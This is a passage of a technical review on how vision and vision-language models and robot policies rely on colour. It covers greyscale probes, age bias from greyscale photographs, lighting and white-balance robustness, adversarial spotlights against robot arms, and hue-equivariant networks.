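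Like Hermann and Lampinen, they then trained decoders on each frozen network's features, in this case to read the usual colour. The decoders were linear probes, which only add up weighted features. At the best layer, accuracy ranged from 40.2% for Swin-V2 to 43.8% for DINOv2. Always answering "white", the most common colour, would have scored 14.0%. The probes scored 33 to 40 points higher on colour pictures, so visible colour was still a much better guide.

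Greyscale pictures can contain other clues to colour, and Chen and colleagues used three controls to deal with them:

- **Brightness.** Lemons are usually lighter than aubergines, even in grey. Histogram equalisation reduces this clue by spreading each picture's greys over the whole range from black to white. It lowered DINOv2's score from 48.6% to 43.8%, so brightness had helped, but only a little.
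- **Memorised objects.** A probe trained on bananas could simply learn that bananas are yellow. Chen and colleagues therefore tested each probe only on kinds of object that were missing from its training data. To get a grey banana right, the probe had to use something that bananas share with other yellow things.
- **Traces of the original colour.** Different hues can leave different greys behind. Chen and colleagues converted the Visual CounterFact pictures to greyscale and tried to recover both colours. For a blue strawberry, that means looking for the blue of the picture and the usual red. The probes did little better than guessing on the colours in the recoloured pictures, but they could still predict the usual ones.

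These controls make it likely that the probes read the usual colour from information about the kind of object. It is less clear how specific that information is. If many of the brown objects are animals, for instance, a probe could get their colour right by detecting fur. Chen and colleagues don't try to rule this out, because they count texture and material as part of what identifies an object.

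Chen and colleagues also asked three complete vision-language models for the colour of the object in each greyscale picture. Molmo answered "gray" for 23.4% of the kinds of object, PaliGemma for 17.3% and mPLUG-Owl for 14.9%. These scores exaggerate the problem, because "gray" was the only answer that counted as correct. A swan still looks white in greyscale, and about 24% of the objects in the collection are usually white or black.

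### Taking grey photographs for old ones

Zhou, Qing and colleagues (2026) tested in *Seeing Time* whether models treat greyscale as a sign of age. They collected 1,028 colour photographs taken between 1952 and 2025 and left out any with a visible date. They showed models two photographs from the same category, such as sports or electronics, and asked which was older. Each of the 1,200 pairs appeared in three versions: both photographs in colour, only the older one in grey, and only the newer one in grey.

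The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the ten models. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows how often the model chose the grey photograph as the older one. The grey photograph was older in half of these cases, so a model that ignored colour should choose it about 50% of the time.

| Model | Both in colour | Older one grey | Newer one grey | Chose the grey one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
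| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3 | 88.2 | 78.8 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.0 | 86.3 | 56.8 | 65 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.8 | 87.5 | 55.8 | 66 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9 | 90.6 | 24.9 | 83 |

Zhou and colleagues measure the bias as the difference in score between the two versions with a grey photograph. The difference is 9.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.5 for GPT-5.2 and 65.7 for InternVL3.5-8B. It combines the benefit of a helpful cue with the harm of a misleading one. The harm alone is the drop in score from the colour version to the version with the newer photograph in grey, which is 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20.2 for GPT-5.2 and 40.0 for InternVL3.5-8B.

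Greyscale is reasonable weak evidence of age, since black-and-white photographs are older on average, but the models often gave it more weight than better evidence in the scene. GPT-5.2 could usually find that better evidence, as it got 77% of the pairs right when both photographs were in colour. InternVL3.5-8B scored well below the 50% expected from guessing when the newer photograph was grey, so it was probably following the misleading cue, as the network trained on Coloured MNIST did.

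The bias fell when the prompt asked the model to consider whether its answer would stay the same if the two photographs swapped their colour properties. For five open models, the average difference between the two grey versions dropped from 48.5 to 27.5 points. With this prompt, the difference was 8.1 points for electronics and 37.6 for sports, probably because the design of phones and computers gives better clues to their age than a football match does.

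### Coloured words

Colour can also affect how a model interprets text in a picture. Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, wrote 100 short sentences that mixed praise and criticism, such as one calling a system excellent but its design terrible. They turned each sentence into an image with black text on white, then made copies in which either the positive or the negative words had a different colour. The wording and layout stayed the same. They asked four models whether each sentence was positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), and calculated:

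bias = average score with coloured words − average score with all words in black

Qwen2-VL-7B shifted by up to +0.42 when the positive words were green or blue, and by up to −0.48 when the negative words were red. A shift of +0.42 would result if 42 of the 100 sentences moved up one step, for example from neutral to positive. IDEFICS2-8B shifted by up to +0.16 and −0.36. Two LLaVA models shifted by at most 0.06 in either direction. These are the largest shifts from 36 combinations of colour, strength and type of word, so the LLaVA shifts could easily be due to chance.

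The effect may come from emphasis rather than from the meaning of red or green. A coloured word stands out among black ones, which could give it more weight whatever its colour. Ide and colleagues found that colouring a single word green moved its CLIP features towards "good", while blue moved them the other way. But colouring positive words blue made Qwen2-VL's answers more positive, which fits emphasis better. Comparing coloured words with bold black ones would help separate the two explanations.

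The colours also differed in brightness. At the strongest setting, yellow text had a luminance of about 121 and blue text only about 16, which is close to black. Differences in results between hues may therefore partly reflect how easy the words were to read.

Sentence structure also affected the models' answers. In longer sentences with all the praise in one half and all the criticism in the other, Qwen2-VL always followed the second half, and colour made no difference. IDEFICS2 followed the first half 93% of the time, but its average score still varied by 0.78 across the colours. All four are small, older open models, so these results are weak evidence of how the leading models handle coloured text.

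### Larger and newer models

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 vision-language models in *ColorBench*. For their robustness test, they chose 493 pictures with questions whose answers didn't depend on colour. They made nine recoloured copies of each picture by rotating the hue by 90°, 180° or 270° in one of three regions: the whole picture, the part relevant to the question, or the largest part unrelated to it. A model passed on a picture only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine copies.

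GPT-4o passed on 46.2% of the pictures, Gemini 2 Flash on 70.7% and InternVL2.5-78B, an open model, on 86.2%. This measure is stricter than ordinary accuracy because a model fails on a picture if it gets even one of the ten versions wrong. A model with a 92.6% chance of answering each version correctly would pass on about 46% of the pictures (0.926¹⁰) if its mistakes were independent. GPT-4o's mistakes were probably not independent, but it could still have answered correctly on most of the recoloured copies.

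Some of the failures may have been unrelated to colour. When Liang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, its score rose to 69.9% on the same pictures. A model that answers inconsistently could fail this test even if colour had no effect on it. Asking the model the same question ten times about the unaltered picture would show how often its answers vary.

ColorBench also includes tasks in which colour is misleading, such as optical illusions and finding camouflaged animals. Most models did better on these when the pictures were in greyscale. On most of the other tasks, which ask about colours directly, they did worse in greyscale, as expected.

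More recent models can detect many colour differences but sometimes fail to use them consistently. In *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed models two copies of a colour chart, one tinted. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the untinted chart in all 24 trials. Claude Opus 4.7 named the tint correctly every time but picked the untinted chart in only 67% of trials. All three were right in 88% to 92% of trials when judging which of two pairs of colours differed more.

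The models did much worse at naming single patches of colour, matching the reference name for only two or three of eight patches under standard daylight. However, a formula rather than human judges chose the reference names, so some of the mismatches may be reasonable. These tests measure how well a model perceives colour. ColorBench's robustness test instead measures whether recolouring an object changes the model's answer to a question unrelated to colour.

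### A colour swap inside the encoder

If an encoder discarded colour, the language model could answer questions about a picture's colours only from what it learned in training. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) studied how the features of one common encoder, SigLIP2, change when a picture's red and blue channels are swapped. They found that at least this encoder keeps colour information in an orderly form.

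This swap turns a yellow pixel of the school bus (240, 190, 30) light blue (30, 190, 240). Green and the sum of red and blue stay the same, while the difference between red and blue changes sign, from 210 to −210. The swap is an orthogonal transformation, so it preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. Doing it twice restores the original, so no information is lost.

SigLIP2 describes each patch of a picture with 768 numbers. Allakhverdov and colleagues compared the features of 1,024 photographs with those of their colour-swapped copies and looked for one matrix, Q, that would work for every patch:

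features of swapped patch ≈ Q × features of original patch

They required Q to be orthogonal and to cancel itself out when applied twice, like the swap itself. To see what Q did, they applied it to the features of new photographs and passed the results to a separate network that they had trained to rebuild pictures from features. The rebuilt pictures had red and blue exchanged, and looked almost identical to those rebuilt from photographs whose channels had themselves been swapped.

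Q visibly changes the colours of the rebuilt pictures, which is better evidence that the encoder keeps colour than Q's orthogonality. If an encoder ignored colour completely, its features would be the same before and after the swap, and Q would be the identity matrix, which is also orthogonal. The fitted Q also reverses some directions in the feature space, much as the pixel swap reverses the difference between red and blue. Allakhverdov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fitted a matrix without requiring it to be orthogonal, so the requirement alone didn't produce the result.

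They also found a matrix that turns the features of grey pictures into those of colour pictures. It worked well for things with predictable colours, such as skin, grass and sky. This fits the finding that linear probes can predict an object's usual colour from a grey picture.

Encoders differ in how they organise colour. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared eleven encoders with a model of human colour categories based on a survey of 2,496 people. The model has 86 categories, and a colour can belong partly to several of them. A dark red, for example, may also be somewhat black. Igali and Shamoi measured how different 330 colour samples were from one another in each encoder and in the human model, then correlated each encoder's differences with the human model's. The two masked autoencoders had correlations of 0.67, while the best of the other encoders reached 0.58.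 The gap widened to about 0.46 against 0.28 when they removed the part that ordinary colour distance could explain.

Masked autoencoders are not the most human-like models in every respect, however. Igali and Shamoi cite a study by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi in which CLIP came closest to people's judgments of how similar colours are.

On photographs, linear probes predicted the main object's colour 12 to 14 points more accurately than the background's when they used features from the encoders trained on captions. With features from the masked autoencoders, the difference was at most 2 points. A vision-language model built on a caption-trained encoder may therefore have easier access to the colour of a bus than to that of the wall behind it.

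### Information that a model has but doesn't use

A probe's success, like that of Hermann and Lampinen's decoders, doesn't show that the model uses the information it decodes. Suppose an encoder produces one number for shape and another for colour, and the language model bases its answer only on shape. A probe could read the colour perfectly, but changing the colour would never change the answer.

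In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), a model counted the blocks of each colour in pictures of objects, and its counts gave the right dominant colours 74.6% of the time. When asked directly for the dominant colours, it was right only 35.0% of the time. Given its own counts as text, without the picture, it was right 74.2% of the time. The model could therefore count the colours and compare the counts, but it often failed to combine these steps when it answered from the picture.

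A probe can also fail when the information is present. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a probe on the original CLIP encoder recognised 64.4% of grey objects, but one on mPLUG-Owl's further-trained version of CLIP recognised only 7.0%. Yet a probe on mPLUG-Owl's language model, which receives its visual information through that encoder, recognised 57.5%. The encoder must have passed on the information in a form that a linear probe couldn't detect.

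An experimenter has to change information inside the model to find out whether that information affects the answer. Golovanevsky and colleagues recorded each model's internal values for the same recoloured picture, once with the "this" question and once with the "most" question. They averaged the differences between the two sets of values over the dataset and added the result to the model's values at several middle or late layers. This changed 90% to 94% of the remembered-colour answers to the visible colour. Shifting the values in the opposite direction restored the remembered colour in 46% to 57% of cases.

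Both colours must therefore have been available inside the models in many of the cases where only one appeared in the answer. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the intervention changed the models' answers. It doesn't prove that the same mechanism determines which colour the models answer with when there is no intervention, since a large enough intervention may act through a mechanism that they don't normally use.

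## Changing the light on the scene

A model that has learned to recognise things by colour may fail under a warm lamp, so a test with coloured light is partly a test of colour reliance. Unlike recolouring, changing the light leaves the objects' own colours unchanged. A white wall under a warm lamp may look tan, but a model that corrects for the lamp could in principle still identify it as white.

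### A white wall under a warm lamp

Suppose a wall's pixels are (200, 200, 200) in white light. Under a warm lamp with red, green and blue strengths of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, they become (200, 160, 100), a tan close to some skin colours. A filter that counts skin-coloured pixels could then count the wall as skin. Lighting can similarly distort ratings of skin tone.

The lamp affects some colours more than others. The white wall, which had no hue, now has one of 36°. School-bus yellow moves from 46° to 37°, so the bus and the wall have almost the same hue and differ mainly in saturation. A strong red (200, 40, 40) moves by only 4°, while a green (60, 180, 60) moves by 16° in the opposite direction. Hue rotation imitates coloured light poorly because it shifts every hue by the same angle and leaves white unchanged.

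Dividing each channel by the lamp's strength in that channel removes the colour cast. For example, 200 / 1.0, 160 / 0.8 and 100 / 0.5 all equal 200. Cameras make a similar correction, called white balance, so that white things look white in the picture.

The division requires knowing the lamp's colour, which can't be read directly from a picture. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues describe three cues that help people allow for the light. The brightest patch in a scene is often white, the average colour of a scene is often close to grey, and the difference in colour between an object and its immediate surroundings stays fairly constant when the light changes. All three can mislead. For example, if a yellow bus fills the picture, the average is yellow, and a program that assumes a grey average would attribute the yellow to the light and remove it from the bus.

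Heidari-Gorji and colleagues trained a network to recover surface colours and gave it a task that people had done in virtual reality. The task was to find a grey lizard among five lizards of different colours, in scenes with neutral, blue, yellow, red or green light. One lizard had the same surface colour as the original grey lizard. Another had a different surface colour but sent the same light to the eye as the original had under neutral light. Choosing the first counts as 100% colour constancy and the second as 0%. Both people and the network scored high in ordinary scenes, and both did worse when the experimenters removed the cue from either the surroundings or the average colour.

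A network can therefore learn to discount the light. However, this one learned from the correct surface colours, whereas an ordinary classifier learns only from labels such as "bus".

### When division fails

Division can't restore a channel that has reached its maximum. If the warm lamp were 1.5 times as strong, the wall would give (300, 240, 150), but the file can't store values above 255, so it would contain (255, 240, 150). Dividing by the lamp's new strengths of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.75 gives (170, 200, 200), a pale blue-green. The original red value can't be recovered because any surface with a red value of 170 or more in white light would also reach 255 under this lamp.

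Correcting the whole picture for one light fails when a second light has a different colour. Suppose bluish daylight with strengths of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 falls on the far end of the wall, making the pixels there (100, 160, 200). Dividing the whole picture by the warm lamp's colour corrects the near end but turns the far end into (100, 200, 400), which the file stores as (100, 200, 255), a stronger blue than before. A proper correction needs the colour of the light at every pixel, including those where the two lights mix.

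Even with one lamp and no clipping, dividing each channel by a fixed factor often works badly on finished photographs. Afifi and Brown (2019) explain in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* that cameras apply white balance to the raw sensor values and then adjust contrast, hue and saturation. These later steps are nonlinear, so the light no longer scales each channel of the final image by a fixed factor.

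### Wrong white balance

Cameras sometimes correct for the light wrongly, which makes the picture too orange or too blue. People often discard such pictures, so training sets contain few of them. Afifi and Brown tested what happens when a network is given one.

They started with 1,797 correctly balanced photographs and ten versions of each, made with different white balance settings and camera styles. For each version, they fitted a formula that predicts the new colours from the original red, green and blue values, their squares and their products. The squares and products let the change depend on the colour itself, which division doesn't. To alter a new photograph, their program found the 25 photographs with the most similar mix of colours and applied a weighted average of the formulas for those photographs.

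This method produced about 491,000 altered ImageNet pictures. Six networks from 2012 to 2015, including AlexNet and ResNet-101, lost 10.2 to 11.2 percentage points of accuracy.

Those pictures only imitate camera errors, so Afifi and Brown also collected 518 raw photographs of objects from the CIFAR-10 classes and rendered them with software that closely reproduces a camera's processing. The table gives AlexNet's percentage accuracy on these photographs. RGB jitter randomly shifts the three colour channels, and HSV jitter randomly changes hue, saturation and value.

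| AlexNet's training pictures | Automatic white balance | Varied white balance |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| With HSV jitter | 79.0 | 77.1 |
| With RGB jitter | 79.1 | 77.9 |
| With imitated camera errors | 79.9 | 78.8 |

The 5.8-point loss is much smaller than the 13.6 points AlexNet lost on CIFAR-10 pictures with imitated errors. The two tests also used different photographs, so the gap doesn't prove that the imitation is too harsh, but the raw photographs are the better guide to real cameras.

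All three kinds of extra training recovered most of the lost accuracy. They may have taught AlexNet to compensate for the lighting or to rely less on colour, and Afifi and Brown ran no greyscale test to help distinguish the two. On CIFAR-100, the same three methods lowered AlexNet's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 76.8% to between 72.2% and 73.5%. This drop could reflect the loss of a useful colour cue, but it could also have occurred because every network trained for the same number of steps, so those given extra pictures trained on each original picture less often.

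Another approach is to correct the test pictures without changing the network. This raised the accuracy of the AlexNet trained only on original pictures from 73.4% to 77.2%. The correction program compensates for the light, and the network can still use colour as before.

### Brighter, darker and re-photographed pictures

Many lighting tests mainly change the amount of light. In *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023) multiplied all three colour channels of 50,000 ImageNet photographs by the same factor, which they varied from 0.5 to 2.9, and capped the resulting values at 255. ResNet50 scored 85.8% on the originals, 80.0% at half brightness and 53.9% at the brightest setting.

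The brightest setting destroys much of the picture. Multiplying by 2.9 raises every value of 88 or more to 255, so a mid-grey road becomes pure white and the school bus becomes (255, 255, 87), a light yellow that has little contrast with the road. The drop at this setting is therefore weak evidence of reliance on colour. Despite the title, the test also has no shadows, which would darken only parts of the picture.

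For *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) photographed groups of everyday objects, such as cups and backpacks, at two light levels, with hundreds of combinations of shutter speed, aperture and sensor sensitivity. They tested 52 models on the resulting 37,558 photographs. Several combinations of settings let in the same total amount of light and give almost identical pictures, yet even the five best classifiers were inconsistent on nearly 10% of these matched sets. Colour does not explain this weakness, because the white balance was fixed for each light level.

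*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, a test made by photographing printed ImageNet pictures under different lights. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), it uses six lighting conditions, while an earlier version photographed a monitor with the room lights on or off. Prints are better for studying light because a monitor produces its own.

Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, reprinted 20 of the same pictures and photographed them in four ways. With the camera's automatic exposure, twelve model configurations averaged 28.4% on the released photographs of these pictures, 53.9% on the new photographs of small prints, and 86.3% on those of larger prints taken with the same lens setting as the small ones. Print size alone therefore made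 a 32-point difference. Yuan and colleagues couldn't explain the remaining gap, because the printing, lamps and camera all differed from the original set-up.

The lamp changed in brightness but not in colour. A low score on such a test is not evidence of colour reliance, because it may reflect darkness, blur or a small print.

### Vision-language models and changed light

In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly questioned 155 vision-language models about whether an object's colour, size and shape stay the same when the viewing conditions change. The models averaged 58.8% on colour, 58.4% on size and 72.3% on shape. Overall scores ranged from below 20% for some small open models to above 90% for the best, which included GPT-4o.

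A model that ignored colour should do badly on the colour questions, so they are more informative than a test of object names. But a model might answer some of them from general knowledge, for instance that changing the lamp doesn't change a wall's paint, without working out the wall's colour from the picture.

*AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) avoids this by showing models a reference object and two candidates under a different light, and asking which candidate has the same material. Qwen3.8-27B, the best of twelve open models, was right 79.9% of the time, and people were right 77.3% of the time. When the object's shape changed instead of the light, people did better, scoring 83.1% to the model's 74.1%. The test concentrates on gloss and metallic appearance, so it shows that a current model can allow for the light when judging a surface, but it doesn't show that the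 model can do so when judging colour.

Deliberately chosen lighting is harder for models. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used a generative model to relight photographs and searched for the lighting that caused the most mistakes. This lighting greatly reduced the accuracy of several vision-language models.

### Robots under coloured lamps

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models, which control robots, in a simulator that varied the brightness, direction and colour of the light as well as the shadows. Success rates fell by 6 to 72 percentage points.

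Much of the difference between models came from whether they had a camera on the robot's wrist. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 85.8% with a wrist camera and from 95.3% to 68.2% without one. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. They suggest that the close-up view changes less with the light and shows the shape of nearby objects. A robot can therefore cope with a change of light partly because it has a second view, however much it relies on colour.

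Newer models have nearly solved this benchmark's lighting test. *MambaAct* (2026) reports 95.2% success under changed light, and *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0.5 loses only 0.8 points when the light changes.

Real robots still often fail under strongly coloured light. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the experimenters turned off the room lights and used flashing coloured ones. On the stricter of two scores, π0 averaged 3% over five tasks and the paper's own model, VLAC, averaged 57%. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) describes tests under blue, red, pink, green and warm white light, with 25 trials per task. Across five tasks, success rates ranged from 4% to 40% for π0, from 28% to 60% for π0.5, and from 48% to 80% for ThinkingVLA, which predicts the next view before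 it moves.

ThinkingVLA may owe part of its advantage to ignoring colour. The robot had to choose blocks by the letters or digits on them and cubes by their shape, and its training included cups and plates of various colours. None of the five tasks seems to have required it to tell two objects apart by colour alone. The paper attributes the advantage to the model's picture predictions, which were trained on altered images, but a model given only greyscale images could in principle have done just as well.

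### A spotlight that stops a robot

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, tested this possibility directly. They first looked for the most harmful spotlight in a simulator. The lamp stayed above one point and aimed at the middle of the workspace, while a search program varied its hue, saturation, brightness, intensity, height and beam width. The program scored each lamp by how badly it disrupted the robot:

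score = average distance off course + 2 × final distance off course + 5 if the task failed

The search tried 50 random settings, then used the results to choose another 250. It needed only the robot's movements, not access to the model's weights.

Watanabe and colleagues trained one copy of SmolVLA on ordinary pictures and another on pictures with strong colour jitter. The jitter could rotate the hue by up to 180° either way, multiply saturation by 0 to 4 and brightness by 0.2 to 3, and slightly alter contrast and sharpness. The team then ran 500 trials per condition on each of three sets of simulated tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

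| Task set | Training | Normal light | Random spotlights | Worst spotlight | Normal light, greyscale input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Ordinary | 81.2 | 15.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spatial | Jitter | 79.4 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 80.1 |
| Object | Ordinary | 89.4 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Object | Jitter | 89.8 | 91.6 | 93.2 | 90.5 |
| LIBERO-10 | Ordinary | 58.4 | 22.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LIBERO-10 | Jitter | 50.2 | 49.2 | 47.2 | 47.8 |

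The worst spotlight made the ordinary model fail completely, and in one trial the arm went 115.5 cm off course. Random spotlights did nearly as much harm, so the result doesn't depend on finding an exceptionally bad one. Under a spotlight chosen in the same way as the worst one, the success rate of OpenVLA, a larger model, fell from 84.0% to 1.6% on the spatial tasks.

Jitter seemed to solve the problem, though the jittered model scored at most about eight points lower in normal light. It did about as well in greyscale (last column) as in colour, so it didn't need colour for any of these tasks, which may explain why jitter helped. The ordinary model failed almost completely in greyscale.

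As with Xu and colleagues' skin detectors, the greyscale comparison is not quite fair, because the jitter could reduce saturation to zero. The result also does not show whether the model would use colour if a task required it. Watanabe and colleagues answered that question using a real robot.

### A red ball and a blue ball

The tests used a small robot arm with one camera in front of it and another on its wrist. In one task, which did not require colour, the robot had to put a red ball into a bin with no other ball present. In the other, a red and a blue ball of the same shape lay in front of the robot, and it needed colour to pick up the one specified in a written instruction.

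They fine-tuned SmolVLA and π0.5 for these tasks in three ways: on ordinary pictures, on pictures with the strong jitter, and on pictures with the same jitter but no hue changes. They call the last method ChromaGuard.

With a single ball, a spotlight cut the ordinary SmolVLA's success rate from 67.5% to zero, but the versions with either kind of jitter still succeeded 67.5% of the time.

The results were very different with two balls. In normal light, SmolVLA succeeded in 78.8% of trials after ordinary training, 48.8% after full jitter and 95.0% after hue-preserving jitter. Under the spotlight, the figures were 21.3%, 37.5% and 88.8%. The next table converts the paper's percentages into trial counts, out of 80 per condition, and separates failures in which the robot took the wrong ball from other failures.

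| Model and training | Normal light: success | Normal light: wrong ball | Normal light: other failure | Spotlight: success | Spotlight: wrong ball | Spotlight: other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, ordinary | 63 | 2 | 15 | 17 | 14 | 49 |
| SmolVLA, full jitter | 39 | 37 | 4 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| SmolVLA, hue kept | 76 | 0 | 4 | 71 | 2 | 7 |
| π0.5, ordinary | 38 | 35 | 7 | 15 | 23 | 42 |
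| π0.5, full jitter | 32 | 38 | 10 | 38 | 37 | 5 |
| π0.5, hue kept | 41 | 39 | 0 | 44 | 33 | 3 |

After training with full jitter, SmolVLA could no longer choose the right ball in normal light. It took the right one 39 times and the wrong one 37 times, about what chance would produce. The training did improve its grasping, as other failures fell from 15 to 4.

The jitter itself explains this. Rotating the hue by 120° turns a red ball green and a blue ball red, but the instruction still contains the word "red" and the demonstration still shows the robot reaching for the ball that is now green. Over many such pictures, "red" is paired with every hue equally often. The model could in theory have learned to use the difference in hue between the two balls, which rotation preserves, but this is harder to learn, and the difference disappears whenever the jitter removes all saturation.

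The model may still have been able to tell the balls apart without knowing which one "red" referred to, but the result is the same for the person giving the instruction.

### Why leaving hue alone helped

Hue-preserving jitter keeps the red ball some shade of red in every training picture, so the word "red" still matches its colour. It is less obvious why a model trained this way should work under a coloured spotlight. A red lamp turns a white table pink, but the training pictures never included a coloured cast like this, because multiplying saturation leaves white surfaces white.

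The model may have succeeded partly because the balls had strong colours. Under the warm lamp from the worked example, the hue of a red ball of (200, 40, 40) moves from 0° to 4° and that of a blue one of (40, 40, 200) from 240° to 247°, so they remain easy to tell apart. The cameras' automatic white balance may also have removed some of the cast. The model could therefore have succeeded by recognising a wide range of reds and blues at very different brightnesses, without allowing for the colour of the lamp.

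Further tests by Watanabe and colleagues fit this explanation. When they kept brightness fixed as well as hue during training, success under the spotlight was 60.0%. When they kept saturation fixed instead, it was 87.5%, almost the same as with the full method. Narrow ranges for both brightness and saturation gave 45.0%. Training on very bright and very dark pictures therefore seems to have mattered more than training on different saturations, though each variant had only 40 trials.

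They also replaced the blue ball with a pink one, which has a hue similar to red. The hue-preserving version of SmolVLA succeeded in 82.5% of 40 trials in normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight. All 11 failures under the spotlight happened because the model grasped the wrong object. One would expect this from a model that tolerates some variation in colour but doesn't fully correct for the light.

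### How far the robot results go

With 80 trials, the 95% intervals for the two-ball task in normal light are about 38% to 60% for full jitter, 69% to 86% for ordinary training and 88% to 98% for hue-preserving jitter. These don't overlap, so the main result is unlikely to be due to chance variation between trials. The single-ball task had only 40 trials per condition, so its margins of about 15 points were too wide to show which kind of jitter was better in normal light.

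The intervals don't cover differences between training runs. Watanabe and colleagues appear to have trained one copy of each model per condition, and another copy might have learned to use colour differently, as copies of the agents that learned to seek a yellow line did. They also used only a few objects, one robot and a spotlight that didn't change during a trial.

π0.5 is a more serious limit on the conclusion. It chose between the balls more or less at random in normal light after all three kinds of training, so there was no ability for full jitter to damage or for hue-preserving jitter to protect. Watanabe and colleagues suspect its pre-training. It may also have paid too little attention to the instruction, since Fei and colleagues found that several robot models carry on with a familiar task when the instruction names a different object. The evidence that full jitter destroys a working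 use of colour therefore comes from SmolVLA alone.

A lighting test can be misleading. With full jitter, the same π0.5 couldn't pick a red ball over a blue one, yet with a single ball it succeeded in 77.5% of trials both in normal light and under the spotlight. Someone who had run only the single-ball test would have called it perfectly robust.

### Discounting the light or ignoring colour

A model can be robust to changes of light because it corrects for the light when it judges colours, or because it doesn't use colour at all. Both kinds of model pass a test that can be solved by shape alone. A greyscale test shows whether a model can do without colour, but a model that corrects well for the light might also pass it if the shapes are distinctive. Only a task that requires colour can distinguish the two kinds of model.

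The colours in such a task should also be close enough that a change of light can give one the pixel values the other had. Suppose a white card and a tan card lie side by side, and in white light their pixels are (200, 200, 200) and (200, 160, 100). Under the warm lamp, the white card becomes (200, 160, 100), as the tan card was before, and the tan card becomes (200, 128, 50). The experimenter asks the robot for the tan card in each light. A robot that ignores colour will pick at random both times. One that goes by pixel values alone will pick the tan card in white light and the white card under the warm lamp. A robot that picks the tan card in both lights, over many trials and with the cards in different places, must be using colour and allowing for the light.

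## Training methods and network designs that reduce dependence on hue

If removing a network's dependence on hue stops it failing on recoloured pictures, that dependence was probably part of the cause. In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of 102 kinds of flower. It classified 66.8% of the test photographs correctly in their natural colours, but averaged only 13.4% across hue shifts from −180° to 180°. Adding colour jitter to the training raised these figures to 68.8% and 68.4%.

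The network trained with hue jitter did slightly better than the ordinary one even in natural colours. It evidently didn't need the flowers' exact hues to identify them, so the ordinary network was relying on those hues too much. However, shifting the hue also changes luminance, so jitter may have helped partly by training the network to handle those changes.

### Invariance and equivariance

A network is invariant to a change of hue if its output stays the same:

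output(recoloured picture) = output(original picture)

It is equivariant if its internal features change in a predictable way:

features(recoloured picture) = rearranged features(original picture)

An invariant network produces the same output for a yellow bus and a turquoise one. An equivariant network uses the same weights to recognise the bus's shape in both colours, but it can still distinguish them because the arrangement of its features depends on the colour. Ordinary CNNs treat position in the same way. If the bus moves to the right in the picture, so do its features, and the network doesn't have to learn to recognise buses separately at each position.

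### Inside a hue-equivariant network

In CEConv, a design by Lengyel and colleagues, the first layer makes three copies of every filter, with their hues rotated by 0°, 120° and 240°. A rotation of 120° only reorders the red, green and blue weights. For example, a filter with weights (1, 1, −2) responds to yellow, and its rotated copies, (−2, 1, 1) and (1, −2, 1), respond to cyan and magenta. The network learns one set of weights and calculates the other two from it.

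The table shows these filters' outputs for one pixel of a bus in three colours, each 120° further round the colour wheel than the last.

| Bus colour | Yellow filter | Cyan filter | Magenta filter | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow (240, 190, 30) | 370 | −260 | −110 | 370 |
| Turquoise (30, 240, 190) | −110 | 370 | −260 | 370 |
| Purple (190, 30, 240) | −260 | −110 | 370 | 370 |

Each step moves the three numbers one place to the right, and the last moves to the front. Real filters cover many pixels and produce a map of responses, and the three maps shift in the same way.

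Each filter in the deeper layers combines all three maps, using one weight for the starting map, another for the next and a third for the one after that. The network applies the filter three times, starting from a different map each time, so the maps keep their order. The filter can learn to detect a patch of any colour beside a patch whose hue is 120° further round the colour wheel.

If the designer wants invariance, the network ends by taking the largest of the three values, which is called pooling. In the table the largest value is always 370, so the final classifier can't distinguish between the three bus colours. Without pooling, the classifier receives the maps separately and can learn to accept a school bus only when the yellow filter responds most. When Lengyel and colleagues removed the pooling, their network became as sensitive to hue shifts as an ordinary one, so equivariance alone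 doesn't prevent over-reliance on colour.

### What three rotations achieve

The next table gives accuracy in per cent for natural colours and the average across hue shifts. CEConv includes the final pooling here.

| Network | Flowers: natural | Flowers: shifted | Cars: natural | Cars: shifted | ImageNet: natural | ImageNet: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 | 13.4 | 76.5 | 55.6 | 69.7 | 54.7 |
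| Ordinary, jitter | 68.8 | 68.4 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 69.4 | 67.1 |
| CEConv | 68.2 | 33.3 | 76.2 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 56.9 |
| CEConv, jitter | 74.2 | 73.9 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 65.6 | 64.5 |

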